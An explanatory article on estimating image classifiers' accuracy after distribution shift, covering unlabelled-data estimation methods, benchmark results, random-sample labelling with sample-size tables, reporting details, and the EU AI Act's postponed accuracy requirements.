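One way to estimate accuracy in use is to take the classifier's average confidence, the mean of its largest softmax values. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Few networks stay calibrated under a shift, so a common variant adds the change in average confidence to the test accuracy. If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on its test set, and 87% average confidence in use, the estimate is 90 − 7, or 83%.

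Another method fits a confidence threshold on labelled images. If the classifier is right on 90% of them, the developer chooses the threshold that 90% of them exceed, say 0.62. If 81% of the images seen in deployment exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 81%. The method only requires that the share of images above the threshold still equal the share classified correctly after the shift, even if the two sets contain different images.

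Disagreement between two models puts a lower bound on their average error rate. When they give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of images, their average error rate is at least 10%. It may be much higher, because they can also make the same mistake.

Developers can estimate accuracy on new data, rather than only bound it, by using a pattern that Christina Baek and colleagues described in 2022. When models' accuracies on the original and new data follow a straight line on the probit scale, as they do for ImageNetV2, the agreement between pairs of models tends to follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. If the agreement line has slope 1 and intercept −0.37, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data (a probit of 1.28) has an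 estimated probit of 0.91 on the new data, which is 82% accuracy.

Images from unlisted classes can distort all three estimates. If a classifier confidently assigns a listed class to a computer keyboard, which is not on its list, the prediction raises the average confidence and the threshold method counts it as correct. Two models can also agree on the same wrong label. In the worked example, a method could correctly estimate 82% accuracy on the listed-class images and still miss the fall to 73.8% when unlisted classes are included.

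### How well the estimates work

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, 27 of them image datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

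| Test set | Change in confidence | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita, new cameras | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
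| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

At least half the methods were effective on only eight of the 29 datasets. They did best on artificial damage, which earlier studies had used most often, and none was effective on either set of wildlife pictures. (The counts are slightly harsh on one method, whose score usually falls as accuracy rises. Reversing its sign would make it effective on five datasets.)

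In the training pictures of CelebA, a set of faces classified here by hair colour, most blond people are women. Yu and colleagues observe that networks trained on these pictures tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so a method based on confidence counts these errors as correct predictions.

A method can achieve a high correlation and still estimate accuracy poorly, for example by overestimating every model by 20 points while ranking them all perfectly. ImageNetV2 is a particularly weak test when methods are scored by correlation, because models keep nearly the same order on it as on the original validation set. Repeating each model's original accuracy would rank them almost perfectly, while overstating their accuracy by about 12 points on average. Yu and colleagues chose a ranking measure because few methods estimate accuracy directly and users often want to choose among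 several models, but a ranking is little help to someone who already has a single classifier in use.

No method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled images alone can work under every shift. Suppose two cameras take only blurred night pictures, in which coyotes and bobcats look exactly alike. Coyotes make up 75% of the animals at one camera and 25% at the other, so a classifier that labels every picture "coyote" is right 75% of the time at the first and 25% at the second. The pictures from the two cameras have the same distribution, and so do the classifier's outputs. Any method will therefore give the same estimate for both on average, and that average must be off by at least 25 points at one of them, however many pictures the method uses.

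To rule out such cases, a method has to assume something about the shift, for example that the chance of each class given the image, p(y | x), stays the same. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may be why nearly all the methods worked on NICO++, a dataset in which mainly the backgrounds change. Even this assumption is not enough if the new images look unlike any of the labelled ones, because we can't learn p(y | x) for the new images from the labelled ones.

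Detecting a change is a more modest aim than measuring accuracy. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues tried to detect rises in the share of unlisted images, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. In each test, they gave an ImageNet classifier 4,000 images in batches of 100, and halfway through they raised the unlisted share from 1% to between 2% and 25%. They report that comparing the whole distribution of each batch's scores with a reference distribution detected the change much better than tracking average confidence did.

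Even with perfect labels, a small rise in the share of unlisted images is hard to detect from a single batch. A batch of 100 contains three or more unlisted images about 8% of the time when their true share is 1%. An alarm based on the scores is still useful for deciding when to label more images, but accuracy may have fallen even if the alarm doesn't go off, because the scores can stay the same while the right answers change.

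### Labelling a random sample

Annotators can estimate the classifier's accuracy in use without these assumptions about the shift by labeling a random sample of incoming images and calculating the share it got right. The sample must include rejected images and images of unlisted classes, or it will only measure accuracy on the accepted ones. Annotators should label each image before seeing the classifier's answer, which might otherwise influence them.

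Solving the margin-of-error formula for n gives the number of images needed for a margin m:

n = 1.96² · a(1 − a) / m²

| Margin, percentage points | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 73.8% | Accuracy near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 385 | 298 | 139 |
| 3 | 1,068 | 826 | 385 |
| 2 | 2,401 | 1,857 | 865 |
| 1 | 9,604 | 7,428 | 3,458 |

The margin of error is widest when accuracy is 50%, so 385 independent images are enough to estimate any accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This number hardly depends on how many images the classifier receives. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. If each camera supplies ten images and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1.9, from 385 to 732.

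Detecting a change in accuracy requires larger samples than estimating accuracy once, because both months' figures have sampling error. If a team labels 400 images a month and accuracy is near 74%, each month's figure has a margin of error of 4.3 points, but the difference between two months has a margin of 6.1. A real fall of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. The team could pool several months to detect a slow decline, but this would delay detection of a sudden one.

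A simple random sample also gives little information about rare classes. If a species appears in 1% of the pictures, a sample of 385 will include about four pictures of it. To estimate how often the classifier is right when it reports that species, people can check more of the pictures it gave that label. To find the animals it missed, they also have to look through pictures it gave other labels, and finding each one may take hours.

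Labelling takes time and is often expensive, especially when only a specialist can do it. A monthly sample is too slow to help a driving system respond to an unfamiliar object. Wrong or disputed labels affect the sample too. Still, 385 images are few compared with the tens of thousands that developers commonly label for training, and they come from the images the classifier handles in deployment.

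### What to report with the figure

In the worked example, a developer could truthfully advertise the same classifier and detector as 90% accurate on the test set, 80.4% accurate with rejected images left out, or 78.4% accurate on everything that arrived. Readers can tell which figure they have been given only if the developer also reports how it was measured.

Suppose the classifier is an app that chooses among 40 plant diseases. An adequate report would name the diseases and say that the test set was a random sample of the photographs users submitted in June, with at most one from each user. It would also say that two plant pathologists labelled each photograph and accepted any visible disease as a correct answer. Finally, it would give the rejection rate of 12.8% alongside the accuracy of 80.4%.

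Each of these details can change the result or its meaning. The class list affects how hard the task is. A farmer needs to know the source of the images to judge whether they resemble her own photographs or are laboratory pictures of single leaves. Readers need the unit of sampling (here, the user) to work out the margin of error. The labelling rule determines whether the app is counted as right when a leaf has two diseases and it names only one. The rejection rate matters because a developer can often raise accuracy on the accepted images by rejecting more of the difficult ones.

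### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74*.

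Article 15 of the Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the method of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. It does not mention the unit of sampling or the rejection rate, so a top-1 figure alone might satisfy its third paragraph. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, which should cover many distribution shifts.

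These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them without changing the wording of Article 15. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of these products, so retinal screening software would normally belong to this group. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

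The duty to declare accuracy does not cover every classifier. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may limit the requirements of Article 15 for certain products if existing product law protects people equally well. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate vehicle-approval laws. A classifier that only counts wildlife would probably not be high-risk.

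Providers of covered systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. A requirement to label random samples from actual use would fit well in that guidance, since a test before sale can't show that a system still performs consistently years later.
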